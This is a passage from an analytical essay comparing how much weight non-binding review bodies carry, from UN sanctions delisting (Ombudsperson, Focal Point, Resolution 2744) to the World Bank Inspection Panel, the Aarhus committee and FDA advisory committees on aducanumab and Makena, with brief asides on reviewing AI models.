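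After the second Ombudsperson, Catherine Marchi-Uhel, resigned in August 2017, the post stayed empty for almost a year. Lang suspects that the permanent members had trouble agreeing on a successor. Nobody could decide petitions during that time, so petitioners lost the remedy they had had in practice, even though no state had overridden a recommendation. A court with several judges would have kept working after one of them left.

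Lang argues that the Ombudspersons themselves have made up for the weakness of their office. The former Ombudspersons had all been criminal judges and ran the office accordingly. That was partly luck, since the United States had first wanted someone from a counter-terrorism agency and European states insisted on a judge. The record partly supports Lang. Prost had no security of tenure, yet she recommended delisting in most of her early cases, against the wishes of powerful governments. But Lang's argument holds only while the permanent members keep agreeing on people like her.

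### A hearing without the file

Petitioners hear a description of the secret evidence against them but do not see it. Prost believed she told them enough to answer the case. Their lawyers told Emmerson that they had to guess what the case was, which they called "speculative lawyering". The process was too secretive for him to establish who was right. States could also forbid Prost to pass on information they gave her, and they had to approve any question to the petitioner that drew on it.

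Petitioners learn more about the outcome than they used to. The first petitioners received a "reasons letter" that contained no reasons, and they were not told which state had put them on the list. Since 2017 the Ombudsperson has written a summary that explains the result, and more recently has sent petitioners a redacted copy of the report. The public still gets nothing, so a lawyer preparing a petition can't look up how the office handled a similar allegation, and outsiders can't check whether it treats similar cases alike.

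Lang thinks the high rate of delisting suggests that petitioners get a fair hearing despite these flaws. That may be true for those who won, but the rate is much weaker evidence of fairness to a petitioner who lost because of a document he never saw, and he is the person a fair hearing is meant to protect. European courts also accept secret evidence, but there a judge decides whether the secrecy is justified. Biersteker and van den Herik's finding that the remedy is effective in practice seems right for people who petition while someone holds the post. Their unqualified "yes" on whether petitioners get a fair hearing seems too favorable.

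### A remedy without accountability

Because the Ombudsperson's review is de novo, petitioners don't have to investigate what the committee knew in 2001, which would probably be hopeless. But this kind of review also means the Security Council never has to defend the original decision.

That leaves no forum, in Bovens's sense, to hold anyone to account for a listing. If a government submitted a false name in 2002, the listing may be removed, but nobody tells the government that the name was false, and it faces no consequence that might make it more careful next time.

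Removal from the list without a finding that the listing was a mistake can also harm the petitioner. Biersteker and van den Herik warn that banks and other private bodies may go on treating a former listing as a risk. Such a finding might persuade them to stop, because removal alone leaves open the possibility that the person really was a terrorist and has since given it up.

Abousfian Abdelrazik, a Canadian citizen, needed one institution to rule that Canada had wronged him and another to get him off the UN list. He was visiting his sick mother in Sudan in 2003 when the authorities there imprisoned and allegedly tortured him. The UN committee listed him in 2006, and Canada treated the listing as a reason not to bring him home. In 2009 a Canadian judge found that the government had breached his constitutional right to enter his own country and ordered it to get him back. The judge also condemned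 the UN procedure because "the accuser is also the judge", but had no power over the list. Abdelrazik stayed on it until November 2011, ten months after the Ombudsperson's review began, according to Eckert and colleagues. The Ombudsperson got him removed without ruling on whether he should ever have been listed.

### The people who never petition

Most people on the list never petition, and those who do wait years before doing so. Lang found an average delay of 4.9 years for individuals, even counting only from the office's opening. Organisations petition even less often, and 29 of 168 had done so by September 2022. Roughly half of all individuals ever listed had never petitioned and were still on the list.

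Most ombudspersons can open a case on their own initiative, but this one has to wait for a petition. The committee is supposed to review every name at least once every three years, though Lang reports that member states do not examine the substance of the listings in these reviews. Making the Ombudsperson's decisions binding would do little for people who don't petition, since courts wait for claimants too. Emmerson's proposal for a time limit on every listing would help more, because a state that wanted to keep a name on the list would have to act. Even people who had never heard of the Ombudsperson would benefit.

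### Does the office prop up an unjust list?

Critics, including the legal scholar Gavin Sullivan, charge that the office legitimises an unjust regime. As Lang sets out the argument, defeats in court would probably have ended the sanctions, but a limited reform saved them. American diplomats gave him a similar account but approved of the outcome. They had worried in 2009 that the sanctions would not survive, and they credited the Ombudsperson with restoring the sanctions' legitimacy.

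Lang doubts that the list would have collapsed. He argues that the permanent members value these sanctions too highly, and that the Council runs thirteen other sanctions regimes without any meaningful review. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because courts had barely dealt with the other regimes in 2009. Later events support his argument better. People on other UN lists have since sued repeatedly, and some have won. Aisha Qadhafi of Libya won in an EU court in 2021, and the UN lifted her travel ban in 2023, but her assets are still frozen and the Libyan sanctions continue.

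The office may still have reduced the pressure to create something better. By Lang's own account, the Security Council accepts only as much independent review as it must to avoid a crisis of legitimacy. Permanent members reportedly blocked a plan to strengthen the office's institutional position, and the Council has never extended its remit to another sanctions list. But people have come off the list through the office, and waiting for a proper court would have left them on it with no assurance that one would ever be created.

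### Why the lawsuits stopped

Biersteker and van den Herik list fifty court challenges to UN listings that ended by 2023. Sorted by the year in which each case ended, they show a sharp change:

| Case ended | Al-Qaida and ISIL list | Other UN lists |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2010 | 18 | 1 |
| 2011 to 2017 | 14 | 4 |
| 2018 to 2023 | 0 | 13 |

They read the zero as a sign that the Ombudsperson works and that courts recognise the office as a legitimate place to seek redress. The timing is consistent with this reading. Apart from appeals, the latest EU challenge to an Al-Qaida listing in their data was filed in 2013, judging by its case number, two years after the office gained its stronger powers. Eckert and colleagues had noticed in 2012 that many people dropped their lawsuits once they were off the list.

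But some courts now refuse to hear a case until the person has gone to the Ombudsperson, so the lack of judgments there reflects the courts' preferences as well as the litigants'. Fewer people also have a reason to sue. The committee added 166 individuals between mid-2010 and September 2022, well under half the yearly rate of the list's early years, and it makes fewer obvious mistakes.

The comparison with the other lists is also imperfect. Seven of the thirteen recent challenges came from companies on the Iran list, including banks and shipping lines. Such companies have business in Europe to protect and money for lawyers. Someone accused of fighting for ISIL in Syria may have neither, and would probably not sue in Luxembourg even if there were no Ombudsperson.

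Petitioners whose requests were refused had good reason to go to court, yet none of them appears among the litigants after 2017. Some may have accepted the result as fair. Others may have realized that even if a European judge unfroze their accounts in Europe, they would still be on the UN list.

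## Review bodies whose findings are easier to set aside: the UN Focal Point and the World Bank Inspection Panel

The Ombudsperson can help only people on the Al-Qaida and ISIL list. Anyone on another UN list, for example for leading a militia in Congo or supplying North Korea's missile programme, has to go to the Focal Point, which used to pass requests on without judging them. In 2025 that applied to 536 of the UN's 879 listings (61 per cent), by Biersteker and van den Herik's count. The same fifteen states sit on all the sanctions committees, but they can set aside a Focal Point report far more easily than a recommendation from the Ombudsperson. Comparing the two is therefore a useful test of how much of the Ombudsperson's influence comes from the voting rule. The World Bank's Inspection Panel and the Aarhus Convention's compliance committee are rougher comparisons.

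### A letterbox for petitions

Under the 2006 procedure, a UN official forwarded each delisting request to the state that had proposed the listing and to the petitioner's government, and later to the sanctions committee. The official checked only whether a repeat request contained anything new. The committee acted only if a state recommended delisting.

Governments could also repeatedly ask for more time. According to the United Nations' *2023 informal report of the Focal Point for De-listing*, a request made in 2014 by someone on the Iraq list was still pending at the end of 2023 for this reason. The office received 48 requests in its first three years but only four in 2023, partly because the Al-Qaida list moved to the Ombudsperson. Some people on the other lists may also have decided that there was little point in applying.

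By March 2024 the Focal Point had processed 116 requests, and 58 individuals had stayed on their lists, according to the United Nations (2024). People on the Liberia list did comparatively well, with eleven removed and seven kept on. The war there had ended, and the Security Council later dissolved the list, so peace may explain those removals better than the procedure does.

Aisha Qadhafi, the daughter of Libya's former ruler, is the best-known petitioner. She defeated the EU in court, and again on appeal. She also applied through the Focal Point, with the Libyan government's support, before the committee for Libya lifted her travel ban in October 2023. The Focal Point's report for that year records one successful petitioner from the Libya list, unnamed but probably Qadhafi, who had applied at least once before. Her court victories and the government's support, neither of which most petitioners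 have, probably helped her more than the Focal Point, which could not offer an opinion.

### Resolution 2744: a fuller inquiry with no recommendation

A group of mostly European states wanted to extend the Ombudsperson's remit to every sanctions list. They came close in October 2022, when the Council's resolution on Haiti expressed an intent to consider it. But when the Council renewed the Haiti sanctions a year later, the text referred to the Focal Point. *Sanctions* (2024), a briefing from the research organisation Security Council Report, says some permanent members had opposed the extension. In July 2024 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2744, which strengthened the Focal Point instead.

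The new procedure copies much of the Ombudsperson's. The Focal Point has up to four months to gather information from the states concerned and the UN's expert panels, followed by two months of dialogue, which may include meeting the petitioner. Either stage can run two months longer. The Focal Point then sends the committee a confidential report that summarises the main arguments and gives relevant facts, such as whether circumstances have changed, whether the petitioner has broken with past conduct and whether the petitioner's claims are accurate. But a footnote in the UN Security Council's *draft resolution* (2024), which became Resolution 2744, rules out any recommendation.

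The committee has two months to take up the request. If a member or another state concerned asks for it to proceed, the committee decides by consensus, its normal procedure. If nobody asks, the request counts as rejected.

| | Ombudsperson | Focal Point under Resolution 2744 |
|---|---|---|
| May recommend delisting | Yes | No |
| If no state acts on the report | The name comes off after 60 days | The request fails after two months |
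| Objections needed to keep the name on | 15 | 1 |

Under the Focal Point's rules, Saad al-Faqih would have needed all twelve members who opposed his delisting to change their minds.

An earlier draft was stricter and required a state to recommend delisting. Switzerland objected, and now a state only has to recommend that the request go forward, without taking a position on delisting. Governments can agree to this more easily, but the petitioner still has to find one willing to do it. When the Council adopted the resolution, the Swiss delegate regretted that committees would not have to decide every request by default, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Bolsters Mandate of Focal Point for Delisting* (2024).

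A petitioner who loses may not find out why. The committee gives reasons only "where appropriate" and must agree on them through its ordinary procedure, so a single member could presumably block them.

There is a diplomatic case for treating these lists differently. Many of them concern wars or weapons programmes, and the Council may want to offer a delisting in exchange for a ceasefire. If an independent reviewer delisted a militia leader during the talks, the Council could no longer make that offer. Biersteker and van den Herik note that the Council confined the Ombudsperson to one list partly to avoid interfering with such negotiations, though they see no clear rationale for the difference in powers. Under Resolution 2744, the Focal Point already asks UN envoys about a petitioner's role in peace talks. The diplomatic argument might justify letting the Council refuse a recommendation, but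 it less clearly justifies barring the Focal Point from making one.

### Making the conclusion evident

Biersteker and van den Herik suggest that the Focal Point could get around the footnote by structuring each report so that an impartial reader would see an implicit recommendation, provided the evidence supports one.

Suppose the UN listed a man for commanding a militia. The report might say that the militia disbanded in 2019, that two governments confirm he had left it by 2017, that the expert panel found his account accurate, and that the state that proposed the listing offered no newer evidence. The report would not say that he should come off the list, but a diplomat who wanted to keep him there would have trouble explaining why.

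This seems worth doing, and it needs no new resolution. It would help when a government is undecided, or when its officials back home have to read the report and issue instructions. But the report is confidential, so a diplomat who ignores it risks little damage to their reputation, and even a public recommendation would fail if one member objected. Biersteker and van den Herik therefore also want Council members to ensure, as standard practice, that the committee decides every petition, so that none lapses without an answer. A single member could still block a petition by objecting.

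Their larger worry is that the weaker model becomes the norm. The Focal Point serves fourteen sanctions regimes and the Ombudsperson only one, so governments may come to see the Ombudsperson as the exception and cut the office back to match. If the Council ended the Al-Qaida sanctions, the stronger model would disappear with them. Neither has happened yet. The concern about two tiers predates Resolution 2744, which created them. At an informal meeting in April 2022, Council members discussed an earlier proposal, by the same two scholars and a colleague, for a separate review mechanism suited to armed conflicts. Some warned that it would create a two-tiered system, and there was broad though not universal support for extending the Ombudsperson's mandate to every list instead.

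### Nobody in the post

The resolution asked the UN Secretary-General to appoint a Focal Point within three months. In November 2024 the UN still expected an appointment by the end of the year, according to the United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2025* (2024). Like the Ombudsperson, the Focal Point was to work outside the Secretariat. It was to have three staff and a budget of $793,100, but a budget committee recommended cutting one of the posts.

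More than a year later, there was still no Focal Point. Switzerland's Permanent Mission to the United Nations complained about this on behalf of eleven European states in its *Annual Open Briefing* (2025). Biersteker and van den Herik blame the delay largely on disagreements among the permanent members.

Appointing a Focal Point became harder in 2026. The Secretary-General has to consult a working group of all fifteen Council members, which acts by consensus. The group, like the sanctions committees, is a subsidiary body of the Council, and the Council could not agree on who should chair these bodies in 2026. By July the delay in choosing chairs was the longest since records began in 1979, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, traces the delay to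 a dispute over the Iran committee and the return of UN sanctions on Iran, which Russia and China do not recognise. The chairs were still undecided in mid-September. The UN seems not to have appointed a Focal Point since the Swiss complaint, in which case nobody has yet gone through the new procedure.

Petitioners are worse off in one respect than before the reform. Resolution 2744 replaced the 2006 procedure for everyone who petitions after its adoption, but the new procedure starts only when a Focal Point takes office, according to the United Nations' *procedures for delisting*. Until then, petitioners have to ask their own government to take up the case, as they did in 2002.

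The permanent members have not yet had to reject a report from the new office, because there is nobody to write one. The resolution provides only for consultation on the appointment, but China's delegate said at its adoption that the Secretariat should seek the Council members' consent. If consent is required in practice, one state can prevent the review by withholding it, and would not have to explain overriding a report.

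Something similar has happened to the experts who monitor the Iran sanctions. Russia and China rejected eight candidates for the panel and then, on 17 September 2026, vetoed a text extending its mandate, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). They argue that the sanctions have lapsed, but Britain replied that they remain fully in force. If Britain is right, people on the Iran list are under sanctions with no Focal Point to hear their cases and no panel to give a future Focal Point evidence.

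### Complaints against the World Bank

The World Bank lends governments money for projects such as dams and roads, and has rules on how to treat people who lose their homes or land to these projects. Since the 1990s, people who say they suffered because the Bank broke those rules have been able to complain to its three-member Inspection Panel. The Panel reports to the Bank's Board of executive directors, who represent the member governments.

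The Panel can find that the Bank broke its rules and harmed people as a result, but it does not prescribe the remedy. The Bank's management proposes one in its reply, and the Board decides whether to accept it. The Board may also reject the Panel's findings. Like the new Focal Point, the Panel reports facts and leaves others to decide what to do about them. Unlike in the Focal Point's process, management must reply and the Board must consider the case, so a complaint cannot fail just because no government mentions it for two months. The Bank also publishes the Panel's report.

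Complainants have obtained some remedy in about half of the Panel's cases, according to Lang's comparison of non-binding review bodies, which also includes the Aarhus results. "Some remedy" can include a family recovering only a tenth of its losses. Half is still a respectable result for a body that cannot order anyone to pay, and it suggests that the ban on recommendations may do less damage to the Focal Point than secrecy and the rule that silence counts as refusal.

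In the 1990s the World Bank's Board turned down several investigations that the Inspection Panel had recommended, and borrowing governments often lobbied against them. In 1999 the Board agreed to authorise recommended investigations without debating the merits, and refusals became rare. This made investigations easier to start, but the remedy still depends on the Bank's management and usually on the borrowing government, which runs the project and may not think it did anything wrong.

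### Adopted in Aarhus, ignored at home

The members of the Aarhus Convention's compliance committee serve as individuals, not government delegates, but their findings go to a meeting of all the member states, which can decline to endorse them.

In Lang's sample, the states adopted 89 per cent of the findings, but fewer than half of those were implemented, even counting partial compliance.

A government only has to vote at an international meeting to adopt a finding against itself, and it can leave its successor to carry the finding out. Carrying it out may require getting a new law through parliament or reopening a power station's permit, often against the wishes of the ministry that caused the problem.

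A finding can also be endorsed years after it was first resisted. The committee found that the EU gave environmental groups too little access to its courts. The EU resisted, and in 2017 the meeting postponed its decision, so a count of adopted findings that year would have listed the case as a failure. In 2021 the EU changed its law, and the meeting then endorsed the finding.

The gap between adoption and implementation is much smaller for the Ombudsperson. When a recommendation to delist takes effect, the UN deletes the name, which ends every state's UN duty to freeze that person's money. No parliament has to pass anything to end the UN listing. This advantage comes from the kind of decision under review, so it would remain if the committee voted by simple majority.

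### How much of this is the voting rule?

The gap between the Ombudsperson's unbroken record and the World Bank's one-in-two rate cannot simply be credited to reverse consensus, because the first figure counts recommendations that a committee accepted and the second counts complaints that produced a remedy. The Aarhus states reached an acceptance rate of 89 per cent without a reverse-consensus rule. Governments apparently adopt most of what an expert body sends them when adoption commits them to little. The voting rule probably matters more where acceptance has immediate consequences, as it does in delisting, though the records of the Panel and the Aarhus committee cannot confirm this.

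The new Focal Point will be a better comparison if it ever opens, because its reports will go to the same fifteen states. But it differs from the Ombudsperson in more than the voting rule. It is not allowed to make recommendations, committee members' silence counts against the petitioner, and many of its cases will involve people still taking part in a war. Any of these differences could lower the number of delistings. A test of the voting rule would require one sanctions committee to let Focal Point requests succeed unless all fifteen members objected, and to change nothing else.

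The closest existing comparison for measuring the voting rule's effect is the Al-Qaida list, which the Focal Point served until December 2009. The Focal Point processed 25 requests concerning that list, and thirteen individuals stayed on it. The Ombudsperson then took over the same list under the same committee. But the Ombudsperson introduced an investigation and a hearing a year and a half before the voting rule changed, so a before-and-after comparison would count some of their effect as the rule's.

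## Expert committees on approving and withdrawing drugs in the United States

The UN bodies handle too few cases to support many statistical conclusions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell, has put hundreds of questions to expert committees. Most of the meetings end in a public vote that outsiders can compare with the agency's later decision. No reverse-consensus rule applies to the advice, so the FDA can disregard even a unanimous vote.

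### How a committee works

The FDA has about thirty committees, each covering a field such as cancer drugs or medical devices. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office (GAO), describes the two that review opioids. Each has eleven core voting members, including a consumer representative, and may have a non-voting industry representative. Standing members serve up to four years.

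The FDA can also add temporary members for a single meeting. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied 88 meetings and found that half of the voting members were temporary. The agency therefore has considerable influence over who judges a particular drug.

The health secretary or the FDA commissioner can remove committee members. For the cancer drug committee, an August 2026 notice in the Federal Register requires "good cause" for removal, such as repeated absence or a demonstrated bias. Its members are therefore better protected than the Ombudsperson, who works on short contracts, although the commissioner's office judges what counts as bias.

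Committee members must disclose their financial interests before each meeting. The FDA can exclude someone with a conflict or grant a waiver. It must publish any waiver, with its reasons, at least fifteen days before the meeting. The Government Accountability Office counted fifteen recusals and one waiver across seventeen opioid meetings. The FDA had not issued guidance on how it makes these decisions more than thirteen years after a law required it to.

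Before a meeting, the FDA posts briefing papers on the evidence. At the meeting, the company and the agency's reviewers present their cases, members of the public speak, and the committee discusses and votes on questions the FDA has written. The agency then makes its decision.

If the FDA doesn't act after a committee votes, the outcome depends on whether the drug is already on sale. A company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so the drug stays off the market even after a favourable vote. Patients keep taking an approved drug even if the committee has voted for its withdrawal.

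### How often the agency follows the vote

Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, examined 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 at which committees voted on medical products of all kinds. The FDA went against the committee in 22 per cent of cases, and in three-quarters of these it was more restrictive than the committee. Disagreement was more common when the committee was divided, but they found no link with media coverage, public speakers or members' conflicts of interest.

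Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, looked only at drugs. They identified 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021 and could compare 298 votes with the agency's actions. The agency followed 262 of those votes, or 88 per cent. Chaudhry and colleagues found a similar rate, 85 per cent, in their smaller sample.

Daval and colleagues also concluded that when the FDA disagreed, it tended to be more permissive than its advisers, which seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues. Most of the contradiction comes from when each team stopped counting. Zhang and colleagues followed each product for a year. Daval and colleagues checked new drugs after a year and again in November 2022:

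| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA agreed, one year after the vote | FDA agreed, by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

(The totals in the last column are smaller because Daval and colleagues dropped eight votes that a later committee vote had superseded.)

After one year, the FDA had held back 22 drugs that its advisers supported and approved eight that they opposed. Restrictive decisions therefore made up 73 per cent of the disagreements, almost exactly the share that Zhang and colleagues found. They were more common largely because committees vote in favour more than twice as often as they vote against. The FDA departed from positive and negative votes at similar rates, 15 and 12 per cent, so the imbalance doesn't show that it takes positive votes less seriously.

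Companies whose drugs fail the first time can run another trial and reapply, and the FDA eventually approved twenty drugs that a committee had voted against. Among drugs that reached the market, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. Many of the late approvals probably rested on evidence that the committee never saw, so the eight approvals within a year are a better estimate of the number of overrides than all twenty.

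There is much less data on withdrawals. The FDA followed 23 of 26 votes on safety measures, which ranged from label warnings to removing a drug from sale, and took no action in the other three. It followed six of eight votes on whether to withdraw drugs or uses it had approved on early evidence. In the other two, both about the cancer drug atezolizumab, it asked for withdrawals that the committee had opposed.

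Frequent agreement between an agency and its advisers does not show that the advice changed any decisions, and the same is true of the company panel that endorses nearly every release. Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the agreement: the advisers persuade the agency, they predict what it was going to do anyway, or the agency arranges the meeting to get the answer it wants. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the history of one Alzheimer's drug shows how an agency might try to arrange a meeting this way and still not get the answer it wants.

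### Aducanumab: approval on a question nobody asked

In March 2019 the drug company Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, later sold as Aduhelm, because independent monitors thought the trials were unlikely to succeed. Biogen then reanalysed the data with the FDA's help. Study 302 now seemed to show a benefit, but Study 301 did not.

*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff report for the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce, documents at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in a year. The FDA and Biogen also wrote a joint briefing paper for the advisory committee, although the agency's statisticians doubted the evidence. FDA staff drafted one paragraph of the paper and then asked Biogen to move it into the company's part.

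The committee met on 6 November 2020. FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020) asked members to begin by judging Study 302 "without regard for Study 301", which meant setting aside the trial that had failed. BioSpace (2020) reported the first two votes, and Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab* gives the others:

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
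| Does Study 302, viewed alone, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does Study 103, another trial, provide supportive evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence of an effect on the underlying disease process? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Is it reasonable to treat Study 302 as the primary evidence of effectiveness? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The panel reviewing aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug candidate, did not give the answer that the FDA's framing favored. Panel members also accused the agency of bias in how it had presented the analyses, according to BioCentury's *Aducanumab panel criticizes FDA as it rebukes Alzheimer’s candidate* (2020).

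In April 2021, an internal FDA council also took an unfavourable view of ordinary approval. Three weeks later, the agency told Biogen that it would consider aducanumab under a different legal route, accelerated approval. Under this route, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a substitute measure, as long as that effect is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit and the company runs another trial to check. Aducanumab clears amyloid plaque from the brain, and the FDA approved it on that basis on 7 June 2021. Biogen had until August 2029 to complete the confirmatory trial.

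The FDA had never asked the committee about accelerated approval. The closest it came was the third vote, which was only on whether the drug affected the disease process. Even a unanimous yes would not have settled whether clearing plaque slows a patient's decline, and the accelerated approval depended on that link.

On the day of the approval, Billy Dunn, who headed the FDA's neuroscience office, explained the decision in a letter to the committee's chair, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease* (2021). He acknowledged that the meeting had "not directly discussed" accelerated approval because it had focused on clinical benefit. He had a point in law, since a committee can reject the evidence of benefit and still think that the substitute measure is good enough. But the FDA could have asked the committee about that measure in the seven months between the meeting and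 the approval, and the letter came too late for the advisers to respond to its reasons.

Three of them resigned within days, as members of an ethics board at the police-technology company Axon did over a different decision a year later. One of the three, the Harvard professor Aaron Kesselheim, called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". (He is also a co-author of Daval and colleagues' study.)

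The approval stood, but the drug sold badly. Several large hospitals and the Department of Veterans Affairs declined to offer it, and the FDA narrowed the recommended use within a month. Biogen earned only $3 million from the drug in 2021 and halved its $56,000 annual price. In April 2022, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen had expected Medicare to cover more than 85 per cent of its target patients. Within a month of Medicare's decision, the company announced that it was dismantling most of its sales operation.

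The committee's vote may have helped by putting expert doubts on the public record, though insurers and hospitals could also read the trials. Overriding the vote was expensive because somebody else could still refuse to pay for the drug. Few AI models depend on a single customer in this way.

### Makena: thirty months from notice to withdrawal

The FDA approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, under the same accelerated route in 2011. The required follow-up trial had 1,708 participants, nearly four times as many as the original, and found no benefit. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawing the drug in October 2020, and the manufacturer, which Covis Pharma soon acquired, contested the proposal.

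These dates come from FDA's *Final Decision on Withdrawal of MAKENA (Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate)* (2023) and from the report of the official who ran the hearing, Witten (2023), in *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 October 2020 | The drug centre proposes withdrawal, states two grounds and offers a hearing |
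| 14 October 2020 | The manufacturer requests a hearing |
| 4 December 2020 | The manufacturer files its evidence, after an extension |
| 18 August 2021 | The FDA grants the hearing |
| 17 August 2022 | The FDA announces the dates and publishes the committee's questions |
| 17–19 October 2022 | Hearing and committee votes |
| 19 January 2023 | Witten recommends withdrawal |
| 6 March 2023 | Covis and the drug centre file their final arguments |
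| 6 April 2023 | The commissioner and chief scientist withdraw approval |

The two grounds for withdrawing the drug were that the follow-up trial had failed to confirm a benefit and that the evidence as a whole did not show that the drug worked. Covis knew these grounds two years before the hearing and had the trial data on which they were based, whereas a petitioner to the Ombudsperson has to guess at secret intelligence. Covis could also question the agency's witnesses, and Witten asked both sides what expertise the committee needed. Ten of the sixteen members were practising obstetricians.

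Covis argued that the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk and that Makena might still help a high-risk group. Its evidence came from a subgroup of 87 participants selected after the trial. Covis also warned that withdrawal would leave Black women, who face a higher risk of premature birth, without a treatment.

The committee voted 15–0 that the trial of Makena had not confirmed a benefit. It then voted 13–1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show the drug to be effective, though several members stressed that this did not prove it ineffective. The law permits but does not require the FDA to withdraw a drug when the grounds are met, so Witten added a third question, whether Makena should stay on sale while Covis ran another trial. The committee voted 14–1 against. Even the non-voting industry representative thought it wrong to keep selling the drug while the company found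 out whether it worked. The committee thus voted on exactly what the commissioner had to decide, whereas the FDA had left the decisive question out when it consulted a committee on aducanumab.

The FDA also separated the people who proposed the withdrawal from those who would rule on it. The acting commissioner, Janet Woodcock, recused herself because she had worked on the matter earlier, and Witten came from a different centre. Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval* reports that the agency ended the separation only shortly before the decision, so that the two sides could coordinate next steps. Because all these officials worked for the FDA, the committee was the main independent body in the process.

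In March 2023 Covis offered to withdraw Makena voluntarily if it could wind down sales and let current patients finish their treatment. BioPharma Dive reported that the FDA's commissioner and chief scientist refused and published a decision explaining why the drug's risks outweighed its unproven benefit. According to Fortune (2023), this was the first time the FDA had formally forced a drug approved on promising early data off the market. Manufacturers in earlier cases had withdrawn their drugs once they knew an order was coming.

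Covis received nearly every element of due process that Biersteker and van den Herik list for a first decision, as well as a hearing. But the process was bad for patients, because the drug stayed on sale for 30 months after the FDA's own experts had concluded that it should be withdrawn. The hearing opened 24 months into that period, and ten of those months were spent deciding whether to hold it. Congress changed the procedure for later cases in December 2022. A timetable like the one in the Covis case would be too slow to be useful for a dangerous AI model. It would also be ruinous for a developer whose model had to stay offline during the review, whereas Covis could keep selling its drug.

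### Fewer meetings, and new ways to fill the seats

Committee meetings on drugs were already becoming rarer. Daval and colleagues counted fifty in 2012 and eighteen in 2021. They also cite an earlier finding that committees reviewed more than half of the new drugs approved in 2010 but only 6 per cent of those approved in 2021.

The decline became abrupt in 2025, when the FDA held 14 committee meetings of all kinds, down from 38 the year before (Lawrence, 2026, *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*). The investment bank Jefferies counted seven, presumably using a narrower definition, and found that the agency went against the committee's vote in three of them. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* compares this with a rate of 16 per cent over the previous five years, though seven meetings are too few to establish a trend.

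In April 2025 the health department fired most of the staff who organised the committee meetings. That month the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, said he would remove industry representatives from the committees wherever the law allowed. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reported that by September the head of the agency's drug centre, George Tidmarsh, wanted to stop consulting committees on individual drugs and keep them for general questions. Tidmarsh left in October. His successor, Richard Pazdur, favoured the meetings but lasted less than a month, and the next director was sceptical of them.

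Officials defended the change by saying that meetings are slow and expensive, and that some members have conflicts of interest or don't read the material. These complaints have some basis. FDA staff told Lawrence that the agency had sometimes held meetings for political cover when it had no real scientific question to ask. But several companies wanted meetings and could not get them. Sydnexis, which had developed an eye treatment for children, said it spent millions of dollars preparing for a meeting before the FDA cancelled it. The agency rejected the treatment two months later.

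FDA expert committees resumed reviewing drugs on 30 April 2026, after a nine-month gap. McKenzie's *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial* reports that members voted 6–3 against one AstraZeneca cancer drug and 7–1 for a new use of another. In July a committee voted 9–3 against Capricor's muscular dystrophy therapy. The FDA had cancelled an earlier meeting on the therapy in 2025 and then rejected it. BioSpace's *FDA reviewers vote against approval of Capricor’s DMD therapy* describes a dispute over the briefing papers, and one member who voted no was frustrated by the wording of the question.

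Control over membership has also moved from career staff to the White House, which now has to approve new members, three FDA officials told Lawrence. *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (Perrone, 2026) reported in June that a panel would consider easing restrictions on several peptides, unapproved drugs popular with supporters of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. In July the panel narrowly backed wider use of four of them, despite a lack of solid evidence that they are safe or effective, according to *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026). If the FDA follows that advice, the case will count as agreement between the agency and its independent experts.

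In September 2026 the FDA began a national search to fill vacancies on its advisory committees, with first deadlines in November, and called the committees a cornerstone of its work (FDA, 2026). Whether they meet will depend partly on who runs the agency. Makary resigned as commissioner in May, and on 1 December the FDA was again getting an acting commissioner (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

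### What the choice to ask is worth

An agency that decides whether to consult its advisers seldom has to override them. The FDA can choose not to call a meeting about a new drug, in which case it has no awkward vote to answer and the case is left out of the statistics on how often it agrees with its advisers. The Ombudsperson, by contrast, can take up a petition without the sanctions committee's permission.

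The FDA can also choose whether to consult a committee again after a negative vote. Daval and colleagues' figures imply that the agency eventually approved 26 drugs that a committee had at first opposed. It took only six of them back for another vote, and all six received positive votes. The new evidence may have been persuasive in every case, or the agency may have asked again only when it expected a positive vote. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review, argues that the FDA uses committees for public legitimacy and avoids them before controversial reversals. That explanation fits aducanumab, but it fits less well with drugs whose later trials were so clear that a second meeting would have been unnecessary.

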